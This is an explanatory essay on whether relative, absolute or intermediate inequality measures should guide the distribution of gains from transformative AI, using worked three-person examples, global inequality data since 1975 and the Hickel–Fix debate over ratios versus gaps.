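# Which measure of inequality should govern how the gains from advanced AI are distributed

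## What does it mean to let a measure of inequality govern AI's gains?

A measure of inequality is a rule that turns a list of incomes or fortunes into a single number, so that people can compare one country or year with another. Economists use many of them. The best known, the Gini coefficient, runs from 0, when everyone has the same, towards 1, when one person has everything. The top share is the part of all income or wealth that goes to the richest group, such as the top 10%. Another measure is the gap in money between a rich person and a poor one. These numbers often move together, but when incomes grow many times over, the same change can count as a fall in inequality by one measure and a rise by another.

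Advanced AI could bring growth on that scale. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) use "transformative AI" to mean systems that let machines do every economically valuable task better than people can. They survey many proposals for sharing what such systems would produce, including taxes on capital or computing power, regular payments to everyone, and spreading company shares across the population. Choosing between these proposals, or setting the size of a payment, requires some idea of what a good distribution would look like. A measure of inequality is one way to express that idea.

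### Why AI may concentrate income

People get income from their work or from what they own. The ability to work is spread fairly widely, since, as Growiec and colleagues put it, everyone has exactly one brain. Skills and wages differ, but within limits, whereas capital (machines, buildings, company shares) can accumulate indefinitely and pass to heirs. Ownership of AI is even more concentrated, because training a leading model costs so much that a handful of companies dominate the market. A shift of income from wages to owners therefore raises inequality even if everyone's share of capital stays the same.

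The wealthiest tenth of US households hold nearly three-quarters of household wealth and the bottom half hold about 2%, according to the Federal Reserve's 2025 Survey of Consumer Finances, as reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Public stock is more concentrated than wealth as a whole. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Patel, puts the wealthiest 1% of US households at 54% of all household-owned public stock and the poorer half at 1%.

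Some of the shift away from wages has already happened. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that the US labour share, roughly the part of national income that goes to workers, fell to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, after decades between 60% and 65%. This fall should not be attributed to AI. The economist Gregory Daco dates the productivity gains so far to before the AI boom (Roytburg, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, 2026), and Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, said in November 2026 that AI had displaced relatively few workers.

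Whether AI pushes labour's share of income much lower depends on whether production still needs people. Trammell argues that it always has, and that this has limited the share going to owners. As machines multiply, the workers who run them become scarcer and better paid, and each extra machine earns less. Once machines can do everything, that limit disappears and the owners' share heads towards 100%. If AI cannot do some essential tasks, however, people will spend more and more of their money on those tasks, and the labour share could even rise. Growiec and colleagues also find that the outcome depends on how much AI automates. In their scenarios where AI remains a tool, or automates only some of the essential tasks, inequality climbs at first and then falls back towards its earlier level. The forecast of extreme concentration is therefore fairly persuasive for full automation, but it does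 not apply to every kind of AI progress.

Even a milder outcome raises the problem of measurement. In the economic model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), at baseline settings, a 10% increase in the stock of AI raises wages by about 0.35% and output by about 1.38%, while the labour share falls by about 1%. Workers are better off than before but have a smaller share of the total. People who accept these figures can still disagree about whether those workers have lost ground.

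### Describing, triggering and setting a target

A measure could "govern" the gains in several ways, the most modest of which is to describe how income and wealth are distributed. The World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* (2026) finds that the top 10% of earners worldwide receive more than the other 90% together, and that the poorest half of the world owns 2% of its wealth. Calculating these figures does not change anyone's income. A descriptive report can also publish several measures side by side and leave readers to interpret the differences.

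A measure can also act as a trigger, which decides when payments start. A law might start them once the labour share drops below a certain level, or once the top tenth's share of income rises above one. A trigger doesn't have to use a measure of inequality. The Windfall Clause, a proposed pledge by AI companies to give away part of any enormous profits, depends on the size of the profits. But a trigger does need a number that is hard to dispute, and the labour share is a poor candidate. The Tax Foundation, a US think tank, notes that the official Bureau of Labor Statistics series put the labour share at 53% in the second quarter of 2026, while the national accounts show workers' compensation at 50.4% of gross domestic income. A law that started payments below 52% would pay out under the second definition but not the first.

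The most demanding use of a measure of inequality is as a target, either for dividing the gains or for judging afterwards whether they were divided well. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) shows how much the choice of target affects the tax needed to meet it. The paper models workers whom AI can replace and workers who help to build it. As AI becomes more productive, the replaceable workers' wages fall while total output grows, so a tax on the AI-building workers can compensate the others and still leave everyone better off. The government might aim to keep the replaceable workers at their previous income or at their previous share of total output. The tax rate needed to maintain their income rises and later falls, because the same sum is easier to raise from a larger economy, while the rate needed to maintain their share keeps rising.

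The model's equations give simple formulas if the two groups are equally large, count equally in production, and only the AI-building workers make AI. In that case, the replaceable workers' wage before any transfer is 1/√*A* of its starting level, where *A* is AI's productivity relative to the start. Keeping these workers at their old income requires a tax rate of 1/√*A* − 1/*A*, and keeping their share of output at half requires a rate of 1/2 − 1/(2*A*).

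| AI productivity (start = 1) | Total output (start = 1) | Replaceable workers' wage before transfers (start = 1) | Tax rate that keeps their old income | Tax rate that keeps their old share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 16 | 2.1 | 0.25 | 19% | 47% |
| 100 | 5.05 | 0.1 | 9% | 49.5% |

In the last row of the table, the economy is five times its starting size, and one target requires more than five times the tax rate of the other. The exact rates deserve little weight, because the model assumes that people work just as much however heavily the government taxes them, and in this version all the money moves between workers, with no separate class of owners. The rates diverge whether or not those assumptions hold, because a fixed sum, unlike a fixed share, shrinks relative to a growing total.

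A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions, raises the same issue. Growiec and colleagues point out that a payment fixed in money would soon become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy, and suggest tying it to total output or to the capital stock. That is sensible if the aim is for people to keep up with the economy, but a payment that rises only with the cost of living could be enough if the aim is to keep them out of poverty.

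### A measure and the reason for using it

Each of these aims rests on a moral principle about what people owe one another, which a measure alone does not contain. Growiec and colleagues calculate how inequality would change under each policy and state that they impose no social preference about how much inequality there should be. A government could use their calculations to identify which taxes would lower inequality, but it would still have to decide whether to lower it and how much growth to give up in exchange.

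People can also agree on a measure for different reasons. One person may worry about the top share of wealth because large fortunes buy political influence, another because nobody could deserve so much. They would disagree about the measure if strict campaign laws removed that influence. Trammell gives weight to the first kind of reason. On this view, the main case for spreading the ownership of capital in an automated economy is that it spreads power. If power were no concern, the state might as well own all the capital and share the proceeds equally.

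Choosing a statistic can easily settle a moral question by accident. Growiec and colleagues call an equal payment to everyone, leaving aside who pays for it, "neutral for inequality" because it does not change the variance of incomes (a measure of how widely they spread around the average). A footnote adds that the Gini coefficient would change slightly. The payment does leave the variance in money unchanged, but the paper's own measure first divides every income by the average. An equal payment raises the average, so inequality falls by that measure. Whether giving everyone the same sum makes a society more equal is one of the main disputes between the rival views, and here the answer depends on whether incomes are divided by the average.

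Four views about what should count have the most support. Some people favour relative measures, which compare ratios and shares, so multiplying every income by the same number leaves inequality unchanged. Others favour absolute measures, which compare gaps in money, so giving everyone the same sum leaves inequality unchanged. Sufficientarians hold that justice requires everyone to have enough, and that inequality above that level matters less or not at all. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of what others have.

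Sufficientarianism and prioritarianism are principles, not measures of inequality, and a person could hold either without caring about inequality in itself. They belong in the comparison because either could also guide how AI's gains are distributed. A fund that aims to bring everyone up to a minimum has as definite a target as one that aims to lower the Gini coefficient.

### What to distribute, and among whom

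The choice of what to measure, such as income or wealth, can also matter as much as the formula. According to *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026), the highest-earning fifth of US households received 52% of all income in 2024, and the lowest-earning fifth received 3%. US wealth is distributed far more unevenly, as the survey figures above show, and a policy can change one distribution without changing the other.

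Growiec and colleagues consider an extreme case in which machines do all the work. The state could tax away all income from capital and pay it out equally, or it could give everyone an equal stake in the capital itself, a policy known as universal basic capital. Both policies produce equal incomes, but under the tax a few people still own all the capital, whereas universal basic capital also makes ownership equal. The two societies would therefore score the same on a measure of income inequality and very differently on a measure of wealth inequality. Growiec and colleagues suspect that the difference in ownership would eventually affect incomes too, because owners who face such a tax have a strong incentive to hide their capital, move it abroad or fight any increase in the payment. Under universal basic capital, ownership can become concentrated again if people may sell their stakes.

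Access to AI might also be shared. In a survey that Barr cites, 43% of US workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, against 10% of those with a high school education or less. Strong competition could make AI cheap enough for small firms and ordinary workers everywhere, even if ownership of AI companies stayed concentrated. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a broader standard based on what people become durably able to do and be, with profit and national output as partial signals at best. This standard is richer than money or access but much harder to write into the rules of a fund. Ruan also lists what any such evaluation has to state openly, including who the beneficiaries are, the starting point for comparison, and any thresholds. The list is useful even to someone who measures only income.

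Choosing a measure of inequality doesn't settle who benefits, because a fund for Americans and a fund for the world could adopt the same measure and pay entirely different people. A national measure covers only residents, so if foreigners own the AI that a country uses, the profits go abroad and never enter the figures. Inequality at home could look quite stable while most of the gains went elsewhere. Trammell expects full automation to be especially hard on poor countries, which have grown quickly in recent decades by putting their plentiful labour to better use and would lose that route to growth.

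### Three people and a tenfold rise

A small example lets us compare the four answers on the same cases. Three people have incomes of 1, 10 and 100 thousand dollars a year, so the poorest has less than three dollars a day. AI then raises their total income tenfold, from 111 to 1,110 thousand dollars a year, which leaves 999 thousand dollars a year of new income to divide. The table shows three ways to divide it.

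| | Poorest | Middle | Richest | Gain to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 10 | 100 | – |
| Proportional growth | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 9, 90 and 900 |
| Growth that favours the poor | 30 | 200 | 880 | 29, 190 and 780 |
| Equal dividend | 334 | 343 | 433 | 333 each |

Prices, people's needs and the total are the same in all three cases. Keeping the total fixed may make the more equal cases look better than they would be in practice, because Trammell expects heavy taxes on capital to slow growth in an automated economy, which could leave less to divide under a real equal dividend. Everyone gains in every case, so the example avoids the easier question of what to do when AI makes some people poorer. Proportional growth is also milder than the outcome that worries Trammell, since the richest person's income here grows only as fast as everyone else's, and under full automation it would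 probably grow faster.

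## How can inequality fall and rise at the same time?

When growth favours the poor in the three-person example, the poorest person's income rises from 1 thousand to 30 thousand dollars and the richest person's from 100 thousand to 880 thousand. The ratio between their incomes falls from 100 to about 29, but the gap grows from 99 thousand dollars to 850 thousand. Inequality therefore falls when measured by ratios and rises when measured by gaps. Both calculations are correct, but the measures differ in which income changes leave inequality unchanged.

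### The rules behind the measures

The most widely supported rule for measuring inequality is the transfer principle, under which inequality falls when a richer person gives money to a poorer one and does not end up the poorer of the two. *The evolution of global inequality* (Bosmans, Decancq and Decoster, 2011) states the principle formally. Economists usually add two more rules: measured inequality stays the same when people swap incomes, and when a population is merged with an identical copy of itself.

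*Rankings of Income Distributions*, by del Río and Alonso-Villar, describes a wide consensus on these rules for comparing two distributions with the same average. The consensus ends when the averages differ, because the transfer principle applies only when a fixed total is redistributed. To compare a poor society with a rich one, a measure needs a further rule about how extra income must be divided to keep inequality the same.

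Relative measures are scale invariant, meaning they don't change when all incomes grow by the same percentage: *I*(*λx*) = *I*(*x*) for every positive number *λ*. Absolute measures are translation invariant, meaning they don't change when everyone receives an equal dividend: *I*(*x*₁ + *a*, …, *x*ₙ + *a*) = *I*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) for every sum *a*.

No measure can obey both of these rules and the transfer principle. Scale invariance implies that incomes of 10, 100 and 1,000, the result of proportional growth, are exactly as unequal as the starting incomes of 1, 10 and 100. Translation invariance implies the same about incomes of 334, 343 and 433, the result of the equal dividend. Under both rules, then, the two results are equally unequal. But both total 1,110, and the richest person could turn the first into the second by giving 324 thousand dollars to the poorest person and 243 thousand to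 the middle one. Under the transfer principle, those transfers reduce inequality. Few economists want to drop the transfer principle, so most have to choose between the other two rules.

Bosmans and colleagues rightly reject the view that scale invariance is just a technical way to make sure that a switch from dollars to cents does not affect the result. Doubling real incomes changes people's lives, whereas after a switch to cents everyone can buy exactly what they could buy before. To deal with currencies, a measure only needs to rank distributions the same way in any unit, a weaker condition that economists call unit consistency. Many absolute measures meet it. For example, every gap is 100 times larger in cents, but the distribution with the larger average gap in dollars still has the larger average gap.

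### The Gini coefficient and its absolute version

The Gini coefficient is the average gap between all pairs of incomes, divided by twice the mean:

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*m*)

The double sum counts each pair in both directions and pairs each person with themselves, which makes *n*² pairs. At the start of the three-person example, the gaps are $9,000, $90,000 and $99,000. They add up to $198,000, or $396,000 when each is counted twice. Dividing by the nine pairs gives an average gap of $44,000, and dividing that by twice the mean of $37,000 gives a Gini of 0.59. With three people the Gini cannot exceed two-thirds, so this is close to the maximum.

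The absolute Gini is the Gini multiplied by the mean, *m* × *G*, which equals half the average gap. It starts at $22,000.

The standard deviation and the coefficient of variation are another common pair of this kind. The standard deviation, √(Σᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *m*)²/*n*), measures how far incomes typically lie from the mean in units of money, so it is an absolute measure. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, which makes it relative.

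| Incomes (thousand dollars) | Gini | Coefficient of variation | Absolute Gini | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: 1, 10, 100 | 0.59 | 1.21 | 22 | 45 |
| Proportional growth: 10, 100, 1,000 | 0.59 | 1.21 | 220 | 447 |
| Growth that favours the poor: 30, 200, 880 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 189 | 367 |
| Equal dividend: 334, 343, 433 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 22 | 45 |

Proportional growth multiplies the absolute measures of inequality by ten but does not change the relative ones. Under the equal dividend, the relative measures fall by nine-tenths and the absolute measures stay the same. When growth favours the poor, the two kinds of measure move in opposite directions, with the Gini falling from 0.59 to 0.51 while the absolute Gini rises from 22 to 189.

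The conflict is hard to avoid when growth is fast. The absolute Gini is mean income times the Gini, so it falls only if the Gini shrinks by a larger factor than mean income grows. If mean income rises tenfold, the Gini has to drop below a tenth of its old value. The equal dividend leaves the absolute Gini unchanged, so in the example the absolute Gini falls only if the poorest person gains more dollars than the richest.

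Similarly, when a poor country grows faster than a rich one, the ratio between their incomes starts to fall at once, but the gap in money keeps widening until the ratio of incomes is smaller than the ratio of growth rates. Joshua Greenstein, writing on the blog Developing Economics, considers India growing at 5% a year and the United States at 1.5%. The gap in income per person starts to narrow only once American income is less than 3.3 times Indian income. By his rough calculation, that is more than three decades away, and the gap would take almost 70 years to close.

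### Measures in between

In 1976 the French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm called relative measures "rightist" and absolute measures "leftist". The labels make sense in a growing economy, where an absolute measure stays level only if the poor gain as many dollars as the rich. They make less sense when incomes fall. *Global Inequality* (Niño-Zarazúa, Roope and Tarp, 2017) describes how British sailors at Invergordon in 1931 opposed a pay cut of one shilling a day because officers were losing a smaller share of their pay. An equal cut for everyone leaves absolute inequality unchanged but raises relative inequality, which was the sailors' concern.

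Kolm's third category, "centrist", covers intermediate measures, which rise when all incomes grow in proportion and fall when everyone receives the same sum. Under one of the simplest, proposed by the mathematician Manfred Krtscha, inequality stays the same if 50 cents of each extra dollar are divided in proportion to people's current incomes and the other 50 cents are divided equally. Each dollar changes those incomes, so the proportional shares are recalculated for the next one.

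Suppose that the mean grows by 1% under this rule. The money that goes out equally does not affect the gap between any two people, and the money that goes out in proportion widens it by 0.5%. Gaps therefore grow with the square root of the mean. The measure that stays constant under such growth is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) divided by the mean:

*K* = Σᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *m*)² / (*nm*)

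This equals the coefficient of variation, a relative measure, times the standard deviation, an absolute one. In the three-person example it is 54 at the start, 540 after proportional growth, 365 after growth that favours the poor and 5.4 after the equal dividend. By this compromise, too, inequality rises sharply when growth favours the poor.

The rule also gives the division of the tenfold rise that would leave *K* at 54. Because the mean is ten times higher, every gap can grow by a factor of the square root of ten, about 3.16. That gives incomes of 256, 285 and 569 thousand dollars. The Gini falls from 0.59 to 0.19, while the absolute Gini rises from 22 to 70. Ebert (1997), in *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare*, notes the same pattern for another intermediate concept, under which neutral growth lowers relative measures and raises absolute ones.

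del Río and Alonso-Villar object that Krtscha's compromise drifts towards the absolute view as incomes rise. The example bears this out. Incomes of 256, 285 and 569 are what the three people would have if 24% of the new income had gone out in proportion to their starting incomes and 76% in equal amounts. For a mere doubling of income, the split would be about 41% and 59%. The half-and-half rule holds for each dollar as it arrives, but not for a large rise as a whole.

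The best-known alternative, from Bossert and Pfingsten, has a worse problem, which is that its results depend on the unit of money. Their rule treats inequality as unchanged if everyone gains the same multiple of *μx*ᵢ + (1 − *μ*), where *x*ᵢ is a person's income and *μ* is a number between 0 (the absolute view) and 1 (the relative view). This adds an amount of money to a plain number, so changing the unit changes the result. With *μ* = 0.5 and the same tenfold rise, inequality stays the same if the poorest person ends up with about $18,500 when incomes are measured in thousands of dollars, but about $10,009 when they are measured in single dollars. If the three people ended up with $15,000, $105,000 and $990,000, inequality would have risen by the first calculation and fallen by the second. Krtscha's measure avoids this because it is unit-consistent.

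Neither proposal identifies a natural midpoint between ratios and gaps. Someone who finds both extremes unreasonable still has to decide what fraction of the growth should go to everyone in equal amounts, and whether that fraction should change as people get richer.

### When the total does not change

The relative and absolute versions of the Gini rank distributions identically when the total and the number of people are the same. The absolute Gini is *m* × *G*, and the mean *m* is then the same for every distribution, so multiplying by it cannot change which Gini is larger. Under the same conditions, the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation and Krtscha's measure (the square of the standard deviation divided by *m*) also agree with one another.

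The three ways of dividing 1,110 thousand dollars rank in the same order in every column of the table above, with proportional growth the most unequal, growth that favours the poor next, and the equal dividend the most equal. Gradín (2021), in *Trends in global inequality using a new integrated dataset*, likewise observes that the relative and absolute approaches converge when average income stagnates.

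A government handing out a fixed sum once can therefore look for the more equal division without choosing between the Gini and the absolute Gini, if its choice of division doesn't affect anybody's other income. It has to choose between them if it wants to know whether the country has become more equal over ten years of growth, or if it sets a target for a year when total income will be different. It also has to choose if how equally it divides the money would affect growth.

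Suppose one policy produces proportional fivefold growth, giving the three people incomes of 5, 50 and 500 thousand dollars, and another produces the tenfold growth that favours the poor, giving them 30, 200 and 880 thousand. The tenfold policy is more equal by the Gini (0.51 against 0.59), but the fivefold policy is more equal by the absolute Gini (110 against 189), even though it leaves all three people poorer than the tenfold policy does.

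Even when total income is fixed, some measures of inequality can conflict. A Lorenz curve plots the share of all income received by the poorest 10% of people, the poorest 20%, and so on up to everyone. If one distribution's curve lies above another's throughout, every relative measure that obeys the transfer principle ranks the distribution with the higher curve as more equal. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on which part of the distribution a measure weights most.

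Growth that favours the poor gives three people incomes of 30, 200 and 880 thousand dollars. A variant with the same total of 1,110 gives them 20, 250 and 840. The poorest and richest people have less in the variant and the middle person has more, so the Lorenz curves cross. The Gini falls from 0.51 to 0.49. But the mean log deviation, a relative measure that averages the logarithm of *m*/*x*ᵢ and so responds strongly to very low incomes, rises from 0.75 to 0.83. Anyone choosing between these outcomes has to decide how much weight to give the poorest person's loss of 10 thousand dollars, and the choice between relative and absolute measures does not help with that.

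### Global inequality since 1975

World incomes have grown enough in recent decades for this to matter in practice. Niño-Zarazúa and colleagues estimated how income was distributed among the world's people in six separate years between 1975 and 2010. They took each country's income shares, mostly from household surveys, and scaled them to the country's GDP per person, adjusted for prices.

| Measure | Type | 1975 | 2010 | Change |
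|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | Relative | 0.739 | 0.631 | −15% |
| Coefficient of variation | Relative | 1.899 | 1.650 | −13% |
| Absolute Gini | Absolute | 3,964 | 6,703 | +69% |
| Standard deviation | Absolute | 10,184 | 17,518 | +72% |
| Krtscha | Intermediate | 19,342 | 28,902 | +49% |
| Gini × absolute Gini | Intermediate | 2,931 | 4,232 | +44% |

The data cover only 77% of the world's population in 1975 and 83% in 2010, and GDP per person only approximates what households receive. But every row of the table is calculated from the same estimated incomes, so the rows have opposite signs because they use different measures.

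Average income roughly doubled between 1975 and 2010, so the ordinary Gini would have had to fall to about 0.37 for the absolute Gini to stay at its 1975 level. That is lower than the 2010 figure for any of the seven world regions listed in the University of Oxford's *Global income inequality down in relative terms, up in absolute sums* (2016). Both measures fell in one of those regions, the Middle East and North Africa, where the ordinary Gini dropped from 0.656 to 0.381 while average income grew by only about an eighth.

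Niño-Zarazúa and colleagues tested how much national policy could have done by recalculating the 2010 figures as if every country had Sweden's income shares but kept its own average income. Both absolute measures were still far above their 1975 levels, although Krtscha's measure fell below its 1975 level. Even complete equality within every country would have left absolute inequality higher than in 1975, because the gaps between national averages had grown so much. Domestic redistribution alone therefore cannot meet an absolute target for the whole world.

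Bosmans and colleagues examine how far someone can move from the absolute view towards the relative one before inequality no longer counts as rising. They define each position by the fraction of new income that would have to be distributed in proportion to existing incomes, with the rest split equally, to keep inequality the same. The fraction is 0 for the absolute view and 1 for the relative view. They used average incomes in 115 countries between 1980 and 2009 and left out inequality within countries. The bottom fifth of the world's people, ranked by their country's income in 1980, gained 8.8%, or $192, a year, while the top fifth gained 1.6%, or $431.

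For fractions up to about a half, every measure in two broad families, one of which includes the Gini, rose between 1980 and 2009. Someone who considers growth neutral when half of the new income is shared equally should therefore conclude that inequality between countries increased. The conclusion that it fell is less secure, because Bosmans and colleagues compared 435 pairs of years and never found a richer year that was more equal than a poorer one by every relative measure.

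Gradín finds a similar imbalance over a longer period, counting inequality within countries as well as between them. Between 1950 and 2019, absolute inequality rose in every decade by any measure that satisfies translation invariance and the transfer principle, with brief dips only in global recessions. The relative Gini rose from 0.68 in 1950 to a peak of 0.70 in 1991, then fell to 0.61 in 2019. Other relative measures peaked at different times, from 1976 for the mean log deviation to 1998 for the coefficient of variation, and one extremely sensitive to the very poorest has been rising since 2005. A later article, *Revisiting the trends in global inequality*, confirms a very robust decline in relative inequality after 2000, which was interrupted by the COVID crisis and is projected to continue until at least 2028.

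The economist Martin Ravallion lists four conditions, any one of which is enough to conclude that global inequality has been rising since around 1990 (Ravallion (2018), in *What might explain today's conflicting narratives on global inequality?*). They ask for very different degrees of commitment:

- A very high weight on the poorest. The share of income going to the world's poorest 5% fell between 1988 and 2008. But with the Atkinson index, a measure whose weight on the poor is adjustable, inequality rose only at a setting of 5, and published work rarely goes above 2.
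- A strong aversion to very high incomes. The top 1% share went from 12% to 15% over the same twenty years.
- A national perspective, in which people's standing among their compatriots matters most. On Ravallion's figures for 1993 and 2012, this standing would have to count for about two-thirds of a person's welfare, and their own income for only a third, before inequality was rising.
- An absolute view of inequality. The poorest 5% gained 7 cents a day between 1988 and 2008, and the richest 1% gained almost $70. The relative Gini slipped from 0.72 to 0.71, while the absolute Gini, rescaled to start at 0.72, climbed to 0.90.

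The absolute view has the firmest support in the data because it doesn't depend on an unusual setting or a focus on one end of the distribution. It assumes only that inequality stays the same when everyone's income rises by the same amount (translation invariance), rather than by the same percentage (scale invariance). Many people accept this assumption when researchers ask them.

The newest figures show global income inequality rising by one relative measure and falling by another. According to the World Inequality Report's *Global Economic Inequality* chapter, the top 10% received 52% of world income in 1980 and 53% in 2025, while the bottom half's share rose from 6% to 8%. Both groups gained share at the expense of the middle, so the Lorenz curves for the two years cross. Although the top 10%'s share rose, the ratio of its average income to that of the bottom half fell from roughly 41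 to 31, if the chapter's growth rates are projected back to 1980. The chapter concludes that income inequality is increasing and emphasizes the top 0.1%, whose incomes grew fastest.

The bottom half's income grew by 1.8% a year and the top tenth's by 1.2%. These rates imply that the gap between the two groups' average incomes still widened, from about $91,000 a year to $154,000. If the rates never changed, the gap would keep widening for about five hundred years before it began to close.

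The trend looks more favourable when measured by consumption. Crespo Cuaresma, Kharas and Suman (2026) estimate in *The present and future of global inequality* that the average person in the top 10% consumed about 40 times as much as the average person in the bottom half in 2000, and 18 times as much in 2025. They prefer consumption because surveys in poor countries record it more reliably than income. Few series show such a steep relative decline, but the gap in money between the two groups must still have widened unless average consumption in the top 10% grew by less than about 3% over the whole 25 years.

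## Should ratios or gaps count when everyone is getting richer?

Economists almost always measure inequality with ratios and shares. The anthropologist Jason Hickel criticized this practice in *How Not to Measure Inequality* (2019), an essay on the website Resilience. The political economist Blair Fix defended it in a reply, *Are We Measuring Inequality the Wrong Way?*, on his blog Economics from the Top Down.

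If average income doubles from $500 to $1,000 in a poor country and rises by half, from $50,000 to $75,000, in a rich one, the ratio between them falls from 100 to 75, but the gap grows from $49,500 to $74,000. Hickel thinks inequality gets worse in this case, while Fix thinks it falls.

### The case for ratios

Fix mainly argues that a difference is meaningless without something to compare it with. A difference of 20 grams is large between two mice but undetectable between two elephants. Similarly, incomes of $1.01 and $0.01 differ by a dollar, as do incomes of $1,000,001 and $1,000,000. An absolute measure gives both pairs the same score, though hardly anyone would call them equally unequal.

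This is a serious problem for absolute measures, but it doesn't show that ratios are the only sensible choice. A gap has to be compared with something, and that could be the price of food or a home instead of average income. A gap of $99,000 a year is large by either standard, whatever the average income.

Ratios are also easier to compare across countries, because converting everyone's income from Ghanaian cedis to dollars, or adjusting it for inflation, leaves them unchanged. Comparing money gaps in Ghana and the United States requires choosing an exchange rate or a common basket of goods, and the choice affects the answer. This advantage is smaller when measuring inequality across the whole world, because even a global Gini requires incomes in a common unit. It also shrinks when rich and poor people buy different things. If AI made software much cheaper but not rent, people who spend most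 of their income on rent would gain little, and a ratio of money incomes would miss this.

Another argument against absolute measures is that they count proportional growth as a rise in inequality. Someone who favours gaps can reply that growth may be worth having even if it increases inequality. That reply works when the measure is only used to describe inequality, but a government with an absolute target would have to count most growth as a failure, including the growth that raises the poorest person's income thirtyfold in the three-person example.

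Ratios also fit the common assumption that a given percentage rise in income matters about equally at every income. Well-being is then the logarithm of income, so going from $1,000 to $10,000 adds as much as going from $100,000 to $1 million. The gap in well-being between the richest and poorest people in the example is ln(100) − ln(1), or about 4.6. After proportional growth it is ln(1,000) − ln(10), which is the same, and after growth that favours the poor it is about 3.4. On this assumption the ratio between two incomes determines the gap in well-being, so someone who cares about that gap should compare incomes by ratios.

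But this result depends on the exact curve relating income to well-being. If well-being is −1/*x*, where *x* is income, extra money loses its value faster as people get richer, and a tenfold rise in everyone's income shrinks the gap in well-being by nine-tenths. A relative measure would then understate how much growth reduces inequality in well-being.

### The case for gaps

How much more people can buy depends on how many dollars they gain, not on their percentage growth. When all incomes grow by the same percentage, new income is divided in the same way as the old, and relative measures show no change in inequality. Using these measures therefore takes the original division as neutral. In the three-person example, proportional growth gives the richest person 900 thousand of the 999 thousand dollars of new income and the poorest person 9 thousand. Moving 1% of the richest person's gain to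 the poorest would double the poorest person's gain.

Hickel accepts that an extra dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one, but he draws the opposite conclusion. Because the dollar does so little for the rich, he argues, giving it to them is a waste, and the richer they are, the greater the waste. Fix agrees with nearly all of this but objects that it supports redistribution, not a particular measure of inequality. When a new dollar goes to a rich person, he argues, society misses a chance to reduce inequality, which is not the same as increasing it.

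Fix's argument is stronger than Hickel's. Hickel relies on a dollar being worth more to some people than to others, but an absolute measure of inequality gives every dollar the same weight. His point supports giving priority to poor people, which doesn't require measuring inequality.

Hickel's argument about time is stronger. Defenders of ratios often say that if poor people's incomes grow faster, the gap will eventually close. Hickel replies that closing it could take decades or centuries, and that the rich may use their power to prevent it. If the poor country's income in his example kept doubling each time the rich country's rose by half, the gap would widen for 14 rounds before it began to narrow. But by then the poor country's average income would be over $8 million, and it seems strange to say that inequality had grown worse throughout.

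The economists Anthony Atkinson and Andrea Brandolini took a more moderate position in papers published in 2004 and 2010, arguing that studies of world inequality should not look only at relative measures. Hickel similarly asks economists who announce a fall in relative inequality to publish the absolute figures too. Publishing both is less helpful to a government that needs a single target. To choose one, it has to ask how ratios and gaps affect people.

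### Goods in fixed supply

AI may allow factories to produce far more clothes, but it can't produce much more land in the centre of a city. When the supply of something can't grow, extra income mostly raises its price. Suppose the three people in the example each spend the same fraction of their income on land, and the total area is fixed. Each then gets a share of the land equal to their share of total income. The poorest person has 0.9% of the land both before and after proportional growth, because rents rise tenfold along with incomes.

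When a good is in fixed supply, such as land, a person can become richer and still end up with less of it. If total income rises tenfold but the poorest person's income only doubles, the share of the land that person can afford falls by four-fifths. An absolute measure can't reliably detect this, because the share depends on how the person's income compares with everyone else's. People who already own land are protected, so the danger is mainly to renters.

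The rule is different for a good that cannot be divided. If there is one house by the sea, the same person outbids everyone else in all three divisions of the tenfold rise. Even under the equal dividend, someone with an income of 433 thousand dollars outbids someone with 343 thousand. The same applies to many status goods, which people value partly because others don't have them. Redistribution that keeps incomes in the same order can change the price of such a good, but it won't change who gets it.

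### Political influence

Money can also buy political influence, and Hickel argues in *Inequality metrics and the question of power* that gaps measure that influence better than ratios do. He imagines a poor person whose income doubles from $5,000 to $10,000 and a rich person whose income rises from $100,000 to $150,000. The poor person spends the whole gain on rent, food and other needs, while nearly all of the rich person's gain is spare and could pay for lobbying, campaigns or a think tank. Hickel concludes that inequality of power is growing even faster than the gap in money.

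He adds that rich people's spending drives up the price of influence. This weakens his conclusion because it makes influence similar to land. If the total amount of influence is fixed, a person's influence depends on their share of all the spare money, not on the amount they have. The table applies this to the three-person example, assuming that each person's needs cost $10,000 a year.

| | Richest person's share of fixed land | Richest person's share of spare money |
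|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 100% |
| Proportional growth | 90% | 92% |
| Growth that favours the poor | 79% | 81% |
| Equal dividend | 39% | 39% |

Proportional growth slightly reduces the richest person's share of spare money, because the middle person now has some too. In Hickel's example, the rich person has all the spare money before and after the growth. Gaps would matter more if the price of influence stayed fixed while incomes grew, as the price of a small bribe might. But lobbyists' wages and the price of a newspaper would probably rise with the economy.

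The Aid Thoughts blog post *The limitations of the absolute Palma index in two graphs* asks whether the richest 1% of Americans have more power in the United States than the richest 1% of Nigerians have in Nigeria. If gaps in money determined power, the Americans should have far more.

Rau and Stokes (2024) provide some indirect evidence on this in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*. They studied periods in which elected leaders weakened the courts, the press and other checks on their power, and counted 23 in 22 countries between 1995 and 2020. The predicted chance that a democracy is eroding in a given year is 4% for a country with Sweden's Gini, 8.4% with that of the United States and 31% with that of South Africa. The share of wealth held by the top 1% predicts erosion best, but only by a small margin over the Gini and other shares.

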